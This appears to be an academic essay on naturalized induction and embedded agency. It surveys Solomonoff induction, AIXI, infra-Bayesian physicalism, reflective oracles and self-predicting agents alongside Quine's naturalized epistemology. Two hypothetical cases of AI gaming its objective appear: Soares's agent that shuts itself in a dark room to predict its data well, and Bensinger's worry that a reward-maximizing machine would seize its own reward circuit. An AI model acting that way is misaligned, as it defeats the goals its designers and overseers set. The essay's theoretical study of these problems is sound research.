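Solomonoff's problem has an exact statement, and naturalized induction did not have one. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, explained what was missing by first restating Solomonoff's problem as a test with a score. An environment *M* produces bits, and *M*ₜ is the bit at turn *t*. Before seeing it, the agent *A* gives a probability *A*ₜ that it will be 1. The agent's score in that environment is

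$$S_M(A) = \sum_t \left[ M_t \log A_t + (1 - M_t)\log(1 - A_t) \right]$$

With logarithms to base 2, an agent that gave a probability of 1/2 to the bit that occurred scores −1 for that turn, and one that gave it 8/9 scores about −0.17. The overall score weights each environment by the number of bits ⟨*M*⟩ that it takes to specify:

$$SI(A) = \sum_M 2^{-\langle M \rangle}\, S_M(A)$$

Soares left open which environments to use for testing an embedded agent (one that is part of its environment), how to score the agent in each, and how to weight them. The test should use only environments that contain the agent, but nobody had a good definition of what it means for one program to contain another. The environments should also include the real world, whose physics may differ from anything scientists now believe. Scoring is difficult because an embedded agent can change what it has to predict. Soares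 asked whether it should score better for building new sensors or for making its surroundings more predictable. An agent that shut itself in a dark room, for example, would predict its data very well. For the weighting, a prior that favours simple worlds needs a measure of simplicity that applies to every possible reality.

A smaller version of Solomonoff induction would not solve the problem. Suppose a predictor considers only short programs that take at most a million steps to print each bit. It has to run many of these for every prediction, so it takes more than a million steps itself. Any world that contains the predictor must take more than a million steps too, so its hypotheses exclude every such world and, as Soares points out, it gives zero probability to its own existence.

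His Heating Up game extends the difficulty to action. An agent faces a box from which it can take one prize, for a reward of 1. It can also crack the box open and take all ten, but this requires a very large computation, and a thermometer triggers the destruction of the prizes if the agent gets too hot. In AIXI's formalism, the environment receives only the agent's actions, so an agent that overheated while working out how to crack the box gets the same result as one that stayed cool and sent the same command. To score an agent at this game, someone has to find it in the environment and work out what else it could have done there.

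### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel's theory, published six years later, offers a way to do both. The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with worlds too large for the agent to model completely. In Kosoy's example, the even-numbered bits in a stream follow a rule that the agent could learn, but none of its hypotheses captures the odd-numbered ones. An ordinary Bayesian might treat the odd bits as coin tosses. If they are not, its errors about them can stop it from learning the rule for the even bits.

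An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss. Suppose the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%, carrying an umbrella means a loss of 3, and getting soaked means a loss of 10. Without the umbrella, the expected loss could be as high as 6, so the agent takes the umbrella. A Bayesian who settled on 25% would expect to lose only 2.5 without it, and would leave it at home.

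The formal definition also allows weights that sum to less than 1. A contribution on a finite set *X* gives each member a weight of at least 0, with a total of at most 1. A belief Θ is a nonempty, closed set of contributions that includes every mixture of its members and every contribution that someone could get by lowering their weights. For a loss function *L*, the expected loss is the worst one in the set:

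$$\Theta(L) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{x \in X} \theta(x)\,L(x)$$

A physicalist hypothesis is a belief about pairs (*y*, *x*). The first element, *y*, assigns an output to every program on a fixed list, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. Most of these assignments give some program the wrong output, but Γ includes them because an agent that has not run a program may have to consider several possible outputs. The second element, *x*, is a physical state of the world, which may cover its whole history, and each hypothesis can use its own set Φ of such states. A hypothesis can link *y* and *x*, for example by requiring the number on a screen to match a program's output.

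Kosoy and Appel use these links to determine which programs a world runs. Their idea is that a world runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different. The bridge transform makes this exact by adding a third item, a set α of the assignments that the physical world leaves open. A contribution θ over the triples (*y*, α, *x*) belongs to the transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

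- The assignment *y* is always a member of α.
- For every function *s* from Γ to Γ,

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma\times\Phi}\;(s \times \mathrm{id})_*\,\theta \;\in\; \Theta$$

In the second condition, (*s* × id)₍∗₎ replaces each *y* with *s*(*y*), χ discards the triples in which the new assignment is not in α, and pr drops α from the rest. If the world leaves some outputs open, the hypothesis should still allow whatever results from swapping them.

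Suppose the only program on the list is the multiplication 7 × 9, an illustration from *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), and the agent does not know whether the output is 63 or 64. In one hypothesis, a calculator displays the output. For α to contain both numbers, the hypothesis would have to allow an output of 64 while the display still showed 63. It doesn't, so α can contain only the number on the display, and the world runs the program. In another hypothesis, the world consists of a stone that stays the same whether the output is 63 or 64. This hypothesis allows both combinations, so α can contain both numbers, and the world need not run the program.

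In an intermediate case, a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 0 and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1. Either way, the lamp is on with probability at least 0.3 and off with probability at least 0.1. These add up to 0.4, the highest probability that the program is not running. Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two possible outputs, this limit is always the overlap between the two distributions.

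The transform would be useless with a single probability distribution because it would classify almost every program as always running. A reasoner certain that 7 × 9 is 63 has no other output to consider, so even the stone would count as running a multiplication program.

The agent's own program, *G*, is also on the list. It takes a history *h* of observations and actions and returns the next action. The agent can obtain its own source code by quining. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers *G* with the red room as input and two possible outputs, raising its left hand or its right. If the physical world would look different in the two cases, the world runs *G* on a red room, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one. The history counts as real only if the world also runs *G* on every earlier stage of it. Without this condition,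 the agent would be responsible for copies of itself with false memories.

A world may run *G* on both a red room and a green one, but the number of copies that see the same thing makes no difference. Kosoy doubts that anyone could count them. Two servers in separate rooms may look like two copies, but it is unclear how many copies one computer runs if it calculates every byte twice to catch errors.

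This approach rules out a short description of the exception for the covered camera, because a hypothesis has to describe any change in the laws of physics in physical terms. Kosoy and Appel estimate that a hypothesis in which the agent sees black forever after would need about as many extra bits as the agent's own program contains. The protection would therefore be weaker for an agent with a short program. The theory also lets an agent reason about its origins. It can ignore worlds that never run *G*, since its choices make no difference there, so hypotheses that explain its existence have more influence on what it does.

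Kosoy and Appel argue that a highly intelligent Cartesian agent would need a lot of data to learn all this from experience, even if, like AIXI, it used Solomonoff's prior, which dominates every computable prior. They reason that a description of the physicalist prior would have to include the agent's source code, which would be long, so the agent would give physicalism a very low prior probability. They say an intelligent physicalist would have the same difficulty with dualism. It is still a conjecture that physicalist agents learn faster. Kosoy and Appel had not proved this in 2021, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says the lack of a learning theory is now the biggest hole in the framework.

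### Preferences that the theory rules out

The original theory also restricts what an agent can want. The bridge transform can establish that a world runs a program, but never that it does not. In the world of the stone, α may contain both 63 and 64, or only 63. In that second case, changing the output to 64 takes it outside α, and the definition discards the result. Kosoy and Appel chose this approach because a closer look at the stone might reveal small details that do depend on the multiplication.

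An agent that prepares for the worst has to take this possibility seriously. If it dislikes some computation, its worst case will include a world that runs it. Suppose an agent cares only about whether the world runs it in a red room, a green room, both or neither, and starts with the losses in the middle column (the numbers are invented):

| Rooms in which the world runs the agent | Original loss | Loss the agent acts on |
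|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 9 |
| Red only | 2 | 6 |
| Green only | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

In each row, the agent acts on the largest original loss among the outcomes that include that row's rooms, whether or not they include others. It originally preferred not existing to existing only in the green room, but it acts as if the two were equally bad.

Under this restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, running more computations can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, and additional copies of itself can do no harm. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. Yet people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel thought it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle and that humans are not perfect physicalists, but they did not rule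 out a mistake in the theory.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes a repair that Kosoy later devised. The new "conservative" bridge transform starts from cases where α is as large as possible, so a world does not run a program unless something in the hypothesis requires it to. The agent can now conclude that the stone is not multiplying, and it can prefer that a world not run some computation.

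The drawback of this repair is that narrowing a hypothesis can add possibilities, which never happens with the original transform. Suppose an agent knows neither a program's output nor whether the physical world depends on that output. The conservative transform then implies that the world doesn't run the program. If the agent rules out every output but one, the transform implies that the world does run it.

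*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* raises a more general objection. It argues that, under some reasonable extra assumptions, the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism even without the physicalist part. If so, the repaired theory must violate at least one of those assumptions.

### Locating an agent by its behaviour

Kosoy and Appel assume that there is a fact about which programs a world runs. Caspar Oesterheld (2017) doubted this in *Naturalized induction – a challenge for evidential and causal decision theory*. Yet an agent's decisions can depend on which programs a world runs. In his One Button Per World problem, there are two possible worlds, each containing a similar agent in a room with a button. Pressing the button creates 1 unit of value in the first world and destroys 50 in the second. You know that the agent in the first world is you. If the agent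 in the second world is not you, your existence rules that world out and you should press the button. If both agents count as you and the worlds are equally likely, pressing has an expected value of (1 − 50)/2 = −24.5.

Oesterheld suspected that claims about which algorithm a physical process implements cannot be objectively true or false, because he saw no way to test them. He considered a behavioural criterion, on which a process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. His main objection was that two algorithms could return the same output for every input but, he thought, have very different "subjective experiences". He gave the example of insertion sort, which puts items in place one at a time, and merge sort, which divides the list, sorts the parts and combines them. He devoted a post to the idea, *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological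 bridges* (2017), which Johannes Treutlein shared on the AI Alignment Forum.

Like this proposal, Kosoy and Appel's theory ignores how a program works inside. If an agent knows that two programs always return the same output, a world that runs one counts as running the other. But the theory requires more than matching results. Although a stone that happens to have 63 carved on it matches the output of 7 × 9, it counts as multiplying only if the carving would have been different had the answer been different.

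Oesterheld also described a way to avoid locating the agent. The agent pretends to be a non-physical entity added to every possible world, and considers how events in each world correlate with that entity's choice. Such an agent never presses the button in One Button Per World, even if the second world obviously contains no agent like it. A commenter on his post replied that updateless decision theory already worked similarly, by treating an action as the fact that the agent's source code implements a certain map from inputs to outputs.

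Quine's behaviourism was mainly a view about evidence, though philosophers often use the word for the view that statements about minds are really about behaviour and dispositions to behave. In Quine's view, children and linguists learn what words mean from what speakers say and do in observable circumstances, not from what happens inside the speakers. By that standard, the difference between the two sorting methods wouldn't matter. Oesterheld's doubt about objective facts also resembles Quine's argument that two ways of translating a language could fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still disagree, with no further fact to make one of them right.

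Quine's psychologist can see the subject in the laboratory and studies its behaviour to find out what its words mean. Oesterheld's agent, by contrast, already has its own program and uses behaviour to find out which physical object it is, if any.

### How the evidence enters

Although infra-Bayesian physicalism removes separate bridge rules from its hypotheses, Kosoy told Filan that the evidence an agent has is still "the evidence of its senses". In her formalism, the physical states in Φ need not mention colours or pixels, but the history *h* that goes into *G* consists of the agent's observations and actions. An agent that has seen a red room has evidence for hypotheses in which the world runs *G* on a red room. Strictly, the agent chooses a policy in advance and does not update, but the policy can give those hypotheses more influence over what it does after seeing red. The theory therefore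 retains Quine's claim that all evidence for science is sensory, even though its descriptions of the world need no vocabulary of experience.

A physicalist agent has less room than Cai to revise the link between evidence and theory. Cai could change its mind about which colour a tile produces, whereas the bridge transform is fixed mathematics. The physicalist agent can revise its beliefs about how the world depends on its program, but not the rule that turns these beliefs into predictions. Kosoy and Appel also have to assume that the agent can trust its memory, because they see no other way to guarantee that it learns.

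The agent can obtain its own source code by quining before it has observed anything, and it needs the code to interpret every later observation. Quine's human subjects can't do this, and people learned about nervous systems by examining bodies. A physicalist agent that had to learn its source code this way would need to search for itself in the world without knowing exactly what to look for. Kosoy and Appel listed uncertainty about the source code as a subject for later research, but added a note that quining might make it unnecessary.

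## Reasoners that predict their own behaviour

An agent that has its own source code may still be unable to predict what it will do. If it runs the code to find out, and the code begins by predicting what the agent will do, the program calls itself over and over and never reaches an answer.

A machine that has to assign exact probabilities to its own behaviour can run into a contradiction. This is a more serious circularity than the one Quine described when he remarked that psychologists are in the same position as their subjects. Demski and Garrabrant compare the machine's task to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and depart from whatever route it shows, so that no map can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows.

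Quine's remark therefore implies that a theory of reasoners should cover whoever holds the theory. It doesn't give a method for solving the formal problem or show that an exact theory of this kind exists. Showing that one exists for reasoners like AIXI required a proof.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The program produces a rising series of numbers that approaches the true probability, though there may be no way to tell how close it has come. AIXI's own choices do not have this property. To choose between left and right, AIXI has to compare their expected rewards, and a program can only approach the two totals from below. After a thousand steps, left might stand at 0.60 and right at 0.58. After a million, right might have risen to 0.61. However long the program runs, the lead might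 still change again.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an environment containing a second AIXI lies outside the first one's hypotheses, so the convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction does not apply to it. If AIXI settles for a nearly best action, its choices are easier to approximate, but they still fall outside the hypotheses.

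Soares showed that weaker reasoners have the same trouble, using the example of a predictor that considers only fast programs and is too slow to be one of them. Programmers can't solve the problem just by adding the missing agent to the list. Suppose two players each start with a list of strategies that the other might use, and each works out the best reply. If the first player's reply is not on the second player's list, programmers can add it. But the second player now has different beliefs and may have a different best reply, which may be missing from the first player's list. The players need lists that already contain the best replies to those same lists. Game theorists say that a prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the truth some probability, and it is hard to find a large set of hypotheses that guarantees one.

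### Choosing the agent from outside

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) avoids this loop by moving the calculation out of the agent. In its framework, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment. At each step, a "space-embedded" agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it actually runs. That may be the proposal, a damaged copy or something else entirely, so the framework covers Bensinger's memory-editing pill. However, an external device with unlimited computing power still runs the code. For a "space-time-embedded" agent, the environment also runs the code, and so controls how much the agent can compute.

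Let π₁ be the agent's initial program and π*ₜ* the contents of its part of the world at step *t*. The best agent is the initial program of at most *l* bits with the highest value *V*, where

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

Here ρ gives the probabilities of what the environment will do, *u* measures how good the history so far is, and γ*ₜ* is the weight on step *t*. The designers choose only π₁.

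One of Orseau and Ring's examples is a pattern of cells in a cellular automaton. The designers want the pattern's "heart" to survive as long as possible while stray moving patterns threaten to destroy it. Suppose one initial program stays still and its heart lasts 40 steps on average, while another dodges and its heart lasts 900. If each step survived counts equally, the second program scores higher, whether or not it contains a model of itself. Orseau and Ring say that scoring programs this way "circumvents" the problem of self-reference, because the best program will deal with self-reference only as far as doing so helps it in its environment.

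This approach also gives up any guarantee that an agent will, even in the long run, do as well as every other agent in all environments. Once environments can read an agent's code, there is an environment for each agent that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

Demski and Garrabrant object that the framework defines intelligence through a super-intelligent designer who considers reality from outside, which an embedded agent cannot do. Orseau and Ring anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledged that programmers also belong to the environment and suggested basing ρ on what humans know about the world. Their designer therefore does not have to stand outside science, as first philosophy would require. But the designer must evaluate every candidate program in a world that contains the designer, and so faces the same problem of self-inclusion.

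Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied a self-modifying agent that treats its own future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), simple approaches based on formal logic can lead one such agent to put off an important task forever. Each version can leave the task to the next.

### Reflective oracles

A reasoner that does its own predicting needs a way to get answers about machines like itself without simulating them. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in general, such as whether a given program will ever halt. A machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary machines, but not all the machines that use the same oracle. Predicting those takes a stronger oracle, but the same problem arises for the machines that use the stronger one, and so on without end.

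Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proved that an oracle can answer questions about machines that use that same oracle, provided that it sometimes answers at random. Each question names a machine *T* that halts with an output of 0 or 1, and asks whether the probability of a 1 is greater than some number *p*. The oracle *O* is reflective if

$$P(T^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(T,p)=1) = 1$$

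$$P(T^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(T,p)=0) = 1$$

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, with any probability.

An oracle that can answer randomly avoids the liar paradox. A machine could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the rules permit a random answer when the probability equals the threshold. If the machine asks about 0.3 instead, the oracle has to answer yes 70% of the time.

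An agent can use such an oracle to make decisions. Suppose that action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and that the agent values these at 0.8 and 0.6. It can't always simulate the results of its actions, because the world may contain other agents that are simulating it. Instead, it describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(\text{action 1}) - u(\text{action 0}) + 1}{2} = \frac{0.6 - 0.8 + 1}{2} = 0.4$$

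and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. The answer is 0, so the agent takes action 0. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this procedure always picks a best action if the oracle is reflective on the question.

Two agents of this kind can play Matching Pennies, in which each chooses heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. If the second player were more likely to choose heads than tails, the oracle would make the first player always choose heads. It would then make the second player always choose tails, which contradicts the assumption. Every other combination of probabilities also leads to a contradiction, except the one in which both players choose heads half the time. That is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the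 agents' choices always form a Nash equilibrium. They conclude that game theory can treat an opponent as an ordinary part of an agent's environment, like a rock or a cloud, without treating players as special objects.

This result requires the oracle to be available to the world as well as to the agent, so Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the laws of physics are computable by a machine with the same oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle also determines which one the agents play. For example, two drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and there is a reflective oracle for each convention. The side they drive on then depends on the choice of oracle, not on anything they have learned.

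Researchers at MIRI used reflective oracles to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds with other agents of the same type. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) likewise gives all players' machines access to one oracle, to end the regress of strategies that depend on other strategies. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's probabilities, although nobody can tell when they have settled. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They say its serious limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat its own improvement. Demski and Garrabrant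 add that it knows all the consequences of its beliefs, which is impossible for a reasoner smaller than its world.

### Predicting actions along with percepts

Reflective AIXI can represent other agents like itself, but its own actions are still inputs to the world. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct way to change that without an oracle. Their "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff induction to a single string of alternating actions and percepts. With *M* as the Solomonoff weighting, the probability of percept *e* after history *h* and action *a* is M(*hae*)/M(*ha*). The agent plans with these probabilities.

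Ordinary AIXI weights a hypothesis only by how well it predicts percepts, while joint AIXI also counts how well it predicts the agent's actions. But joint AIXI chooses its actions by maximizing expected reward, so its behaviour falls outside its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter found few useful guarantees about these actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

They tested the agent on about the simplest environment possible, in which each percept is a copy of the action just taken. Adapting a 2011 result about Solomonoff induction, they proved that some endless sequence of actions *a*₁, *a*₂, ... makes the total probability of the correct percepts vanish:

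$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} M(e_t = a_t \mid a_1e_1 \ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}\,a_t) \;\to\; 0$$

The product of the probabilities assigned to the correct percepts approaches zero if those probabilities keep dropping below some fixed level less than 1. A hundred drops to 0.9 are enough to reduce the product to about 0.00003. Ordinary AIXI's product always stays above some fixed positive number, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses and its actions do not affect the weights.

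The failure disappears if the probabilities of the possible next symbols are rescaled to sum to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for every deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, the rescaled probability of the correct percept approaches 1 as long as the percepts continue, whatever actions are taken. Since rescaling repairs the predictions, the unscaled agent must have failed because it gave probability to there being no next percept at all, not because it gave much probability to a wrong one.

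Two invented hypotheses show how that can happen. In the first, every percept copies the agent's action, and the actions are fair coin tosses. The second predicts a particular run of ten actions with certainty, and its percepts copy the first nine but stop before the tenth. Suppose the second starts with 1/1024 of the first one's weight and the agent takes those ten actions. The first hypothesis gave that run a probability of 1/1024 and the second gave it a probability of 1, so their weights are now equal. The correct tenth percept therefore gets a probability of only 1/2, and the other half is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret such a shortfall as the probability of death, so the agent assigns itself an even chance of dying in a world that only repeats its actions. Rescaling prevents this, but it also removes a shortfall that could have represented a real danger of death.

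Both results are narrow. The negative result depends on a sequence of actions that no program can generate, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. The positive result does not cover environments with an element of chance. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it extends to them but doubt that it does. They also have no guarantee that learning is fast, though it is for AIXI. It is therefore still unknown whether joint AIXI would behave sensibly when choosing its own actions in an ordinary environment.

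### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues combined joint prediction with oracles. Their agents consider hypotheses called "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to whole histories of actions and percepts, and so covers both the agent and its surroundings. The agent's overall prediction ρ is a weighted mixture of universes. It contains a self-model, which predicts the agent's next action, and an environment model, which predicts the next percept after a given action. Both the agent's actions and its percepts change the weights.

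Because an action is evidence about which universe the agent is in, it can be evidence about other agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. An agent that suspects its partner of running the same program might start with these (invented) probabilities:

| Universe | Probability | Agent's reward |
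|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 45% | 3 |
| Both defect | 45% | 1 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 5% | 0 |
| Only the agent defects | 5% | 5 |

Cooperating rules out the universes in which the agent defects, leaving a 90% chance that the partner cooperates and an expected reward of 2.7. Defecting leaves a 90% chance that the partner defects and an expected reward of 1.4, so the agent cooperates. An agent that considered only what its action could cause would keep the partner's chance of cooperating at 50% either way. It would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it would defect.

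Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs encourages this kind of inference. A universe containing an agent and its partner takes about 2,000 bits to describe if they run unrelated programs of 1,000 bits each, but little more than 1,000 if they run the same program. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under Solomonoff's prior, an agent and its environment are never fully independent, and that there is no limit to how strongly a pair can be related.

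This is the nearest formal counterpart to Quine's remark about the theorist and the subject. A psychologist who discovers how other people's retinas work learns something about her own. Meulemans's agent can also reason in the other direction, from its own choice to what similar agents will do. But the resemblance concerns what a reasoner may infer once it has a consistent model of itself, and Quine's remark does not help construct that model.

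For that, Meulemans and colleagues rely on two results. The first is a convergence theorem. Let *v* be the true universe, and let *D* be the largest difference between the probabilities that ρ and *v* give to any future event after the history *h*. If ρ gives every history at least some fixed fraction of the probability that *v* gives it, then with probability 1

$$D(\rho, v \mid h) \to 0$$

as the history grows. The agent's predictions of its own actions become accurate along with its predictions of percepts.

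The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the true universe contains the agent. If programmers change the agent's prior, they may change what it does, and therefore which universe is the true one. In Solomonoff's original setting, the reasoner's prior did not affect the process that produced the data.

The second result is that suitable hypotheses exist. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class that contains every computable universe, as well as universes in which agents use mixtures over this same class. They also construct an alternative, the "reflective universal inductor", whose oracle answers queries about the mixture's own predictions. When a machine fails to halt, a reflective oracle distributes the missing probability arbitrarily between the outputs 0 and 1, whereas the new inductor leaves it out, as Solomonoff did. However, all agents that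 use the new inductor must share a prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

An agent can predict accurately and still choose badly, because it gets no evidence about actions it never tries. An AIXI that never jumps off a cliff, for example, never observes what happens when it jumps. Meulemans and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs about untried actions, such as the belief that they would be catastrophic, can sustain any deterministic behaviour in any environment without events ever contradicting those beliefs.

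### What self-prediction leaves out

An appendix by Meulemans and colleagues lists what a Bayesian theory of embedded intelligence should achieve. It should have broad classes of policies, environments and universes, each including all the computable ones. Combining any of these policies with any of these environments should yield a universe that the theory also covers. The policies should include that of an agent that learns and plans with a mixture over these universes. When there are several agents, fixing the behaviour of some should leave the others with an environment that the theory also covers.

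Joint AIXI fails the requirement that the agent be among the policies, while both oracle constructions meet every requirement on the list. But Meulemans and colleagues deliberately leave out cases where the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy. The list would therefore not have satisfied Bensinger, whose example of a pill involves such a modification.

Their hypotheses can still represent some effects of a pill. Because a universe assigns probabilities to actions, it can predict that the agent will behave differently after swallowing one. Whether the agent uses this prediction depends on how it plans. The version that looks for the best possible policy ignores its self-model and plans as if it could choose all its later actions, even if it correctly predicts that the pill would make it act badly. Another version plans one step ahead and uses the self-model to predict what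 it will do after that, so it could count the pill's bad effects against swallowing it. As it learns, this version also comes to plan further ahead, because looking one step ahead of a self that already looks one step ahead amounts to looking two. But the proof that it eventually plans as well as an unlimited planner needs an extra condition, and Meulemans and colleagues show that Solomonoff mixtures do not satisfy it.

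A reasoner can thus include itself in its hypotheses while still framing them in terms of its experience. Universes contain the agent, but each one is a distribution over that agent's actions and percepts. The program behind a universe may simulate atoms, but the agent judges the program only by the history it produces, and nothing in the theory identifies a percept with charges in a sensor. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, by contrast, has hypotheses about physical states that need not mention percepts. Orseau and Ring went furthest in treating the agent as physical, since their agent is just a pattern of bits in the environment and has no fixed channel for observations, but it need not have any beliefs about itself. Naturalized induction, as defined, requires a reasoner that both includes itself in its hypotheses and treats its data as physical.

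Quine's psychologist easily meets both demands. The finding that light strikes people's retinas in two dimensions is about bodies, including her own, and it does not have to predict the next sentence she will write. If she publishes a prediction and her readers change their behaviour because of it, she can revise the theory to include possibilities she had not considered. AIXI and its successors cannot add a hypothesis later, so their designers have to show in advance that the right one is included.

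Quine also studied people, who already exist and have theories about people, so he did not need to prove that such reasoners are possible. The ideal reasoner exists only as a definition, and a definition that refers to itself may describe nothing.

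## Describing reasoners and designing them

Quine studied people, who already exist, while naturalized induction has to specify an ideal reasoner. But Quine denied more than once that his epistemology was purely descriptive. The claim that he only described reasoning, rather than prescribing it as naturalized induction does, comes from his critics. Jaegwon Kim charged in 1988 that Quine, by handing epistemology over to psychology, had stopped asking what justifies beliefs and asked only what causes them. Stich's *Naturalizing Epistemology* (1993) calls the project it attributes to Quine incoherent, because pursuing it could not give anyone what they want from a theory of knowledge.

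### Norms as engineering

Quine's fullest denial is a 1986 reply to the philosopher Morton White, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* quotes at length. He called normative epistemology a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking" or, more cautiously, of prediction. Like other engineering, it uses whatever science helps. People can use mathematics to spot the gambler's fallacy, psychology to spot perceptual illusions and wishful thinking, and neurology and physics to justify ignoring testimony from occult sources.

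Quine added that epistemology, unlike morals, raises no question of ultimate value. Its norms concern what works for some end, and once that end is stated, the norm becomes a description. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads five times and a gambler gives tails a probability of 0.7 on the next toss. Under the logarithmic score that Soares used, a forecaster who says 1/2 scores −1 either way, while the gambler scores −0.51 for tails and −1.74 for heads, or about −1.13 on average. This is arithmetic, but it gives anyone who wants to predict well a reason not to reason like the gambler.

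In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine called this side of epistemology "the technology of anticipating sensory stimulation". The phrase would also suit Solomonoff's theory, a method for predicting a reasoner's next piece of data. Like the arithmetic about the coin, Solomonoff's convergence theorem is a description, and it becomes advice for anyone who wants to predict.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why the goal should be truth or prediction rather than, say, pleasure or money. Stich saw nothing special about truth and thought that good reasoning is whatever promotes a person's goals. Hilary Kornblith replied that people need reliable beliefs to find out how to achieve any goal. AIXI illustrates Kornblith's point. Its formula assigns value only to reward, but AIXI needs accurate predictions to pick the most rewarding action. Bensinger feared that such a machine would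 seize control of its own reward circuit, and even that would require accurate predictions about the circuit.

### Whether the 1969 essay already contained norms

Quine wrote the reply to White seventeen years after "Epistemology Naturalized", where he had written of a "surrender of the epistemological burden to psychology". Most readers took the phrase literally. Quine repeatedly assured Hilary Putnam that he had not meant to rule out norms, but Putnam could find no other way to read the essay. In *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"*, Johnsen (2005) blames Quine's wording, arguing that "epistemology" in the essay meant the search for logical links between observation and theory, so Quine was giving up only rational reconstruction.

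According to Johnsen, Quine thought that observations alone neither imply a theory nor make it more probable. On this view, the only links between evidence and theory are the ones people make by following scientific method, and nobody can check from outside all theories whether another method would do better. One therefore has to discover the norms people should follow by studying the ones they already follow. Quine had begun this work by 1960, in *Word and Object*, where he considered how a casual observer decides whether two encounters are with the same object. The observer unconsciously prefers the answer that involves fewer objects and less abrupt change, and scientists deliberately apply the same preference for simplicity.

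*What Is Naturalistic Epistemology?* defines the naturalistic approach by a weaker claim, that nobody can work out how people ought to form beliefs without considering how they do form them. People's usual methods may still be bad under this claim. Johnsen's reading makes it harder to explain why the gambler is wrong, since many people reason the same way. A defender could answer that people also accept statistics, and that Quine let them use one part of their theory to correct another.

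Johnsen also attributes conflicting theories among people who follow the same method on similar evidence to the different weights they give to simplicity, generality and the preservation of old beliefs. Scientists can work without specifying these weights, but a programmer has to choose them, as Cai's programmers had to choose how heavily to penalize complexity in a bridge hypothesis.

Carlson finds norms in another part of Quine's work, the clarification of concepts. Quine did not consult psychologists when he explained numbers in terms of sets, but he considered such work part of science because a clearer theory is a better tool for predicting experience. Gary Ebbs, another interpreter of Quine, locates the norms in the methods people use to judge what is true, such as statistics, and regards the study of how words connect with sensory stimulation as purely descriptive. Carlson thinks conceptual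 work can be normative too, though he allows that the disagreement may be partly verbal.

If Carlson is right, some work on naturalized induction is closer to Quine's own practice than one would expect from the word "psychology". Soares wanted to define what it means for one program to contain another, and he would not have found a definition by observing how people use the word "contain". Quine likewise did not learn what numbers are by observing children count.

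Both interpretations depend heavily on what Quine wrote before and after 1969, and Johnsen admits that the essay itself invites Kim's reading. But Quine wrote about norms of inquiry throughout his career, so he more likely expressed himself badly than abandoned the subject for one essay.

### What the engineering reply leaves unanswered

Quine may have meant to provide norms, but not the kind his critics wanted. In *Epistemology as Engineering?*, Wrenn (2006) distinguishes seven versions of the objection that a scientific theory of knowledge cannot be suitably normative, and asks which of them the comparison with engineering can answer by itself.

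| Objection | What a scientific theory of knowledge supposedly cannot provide | Does the engineering reply answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Any norms at all | Yes |
| Evaluative | Ratings of better and worse | Yes |
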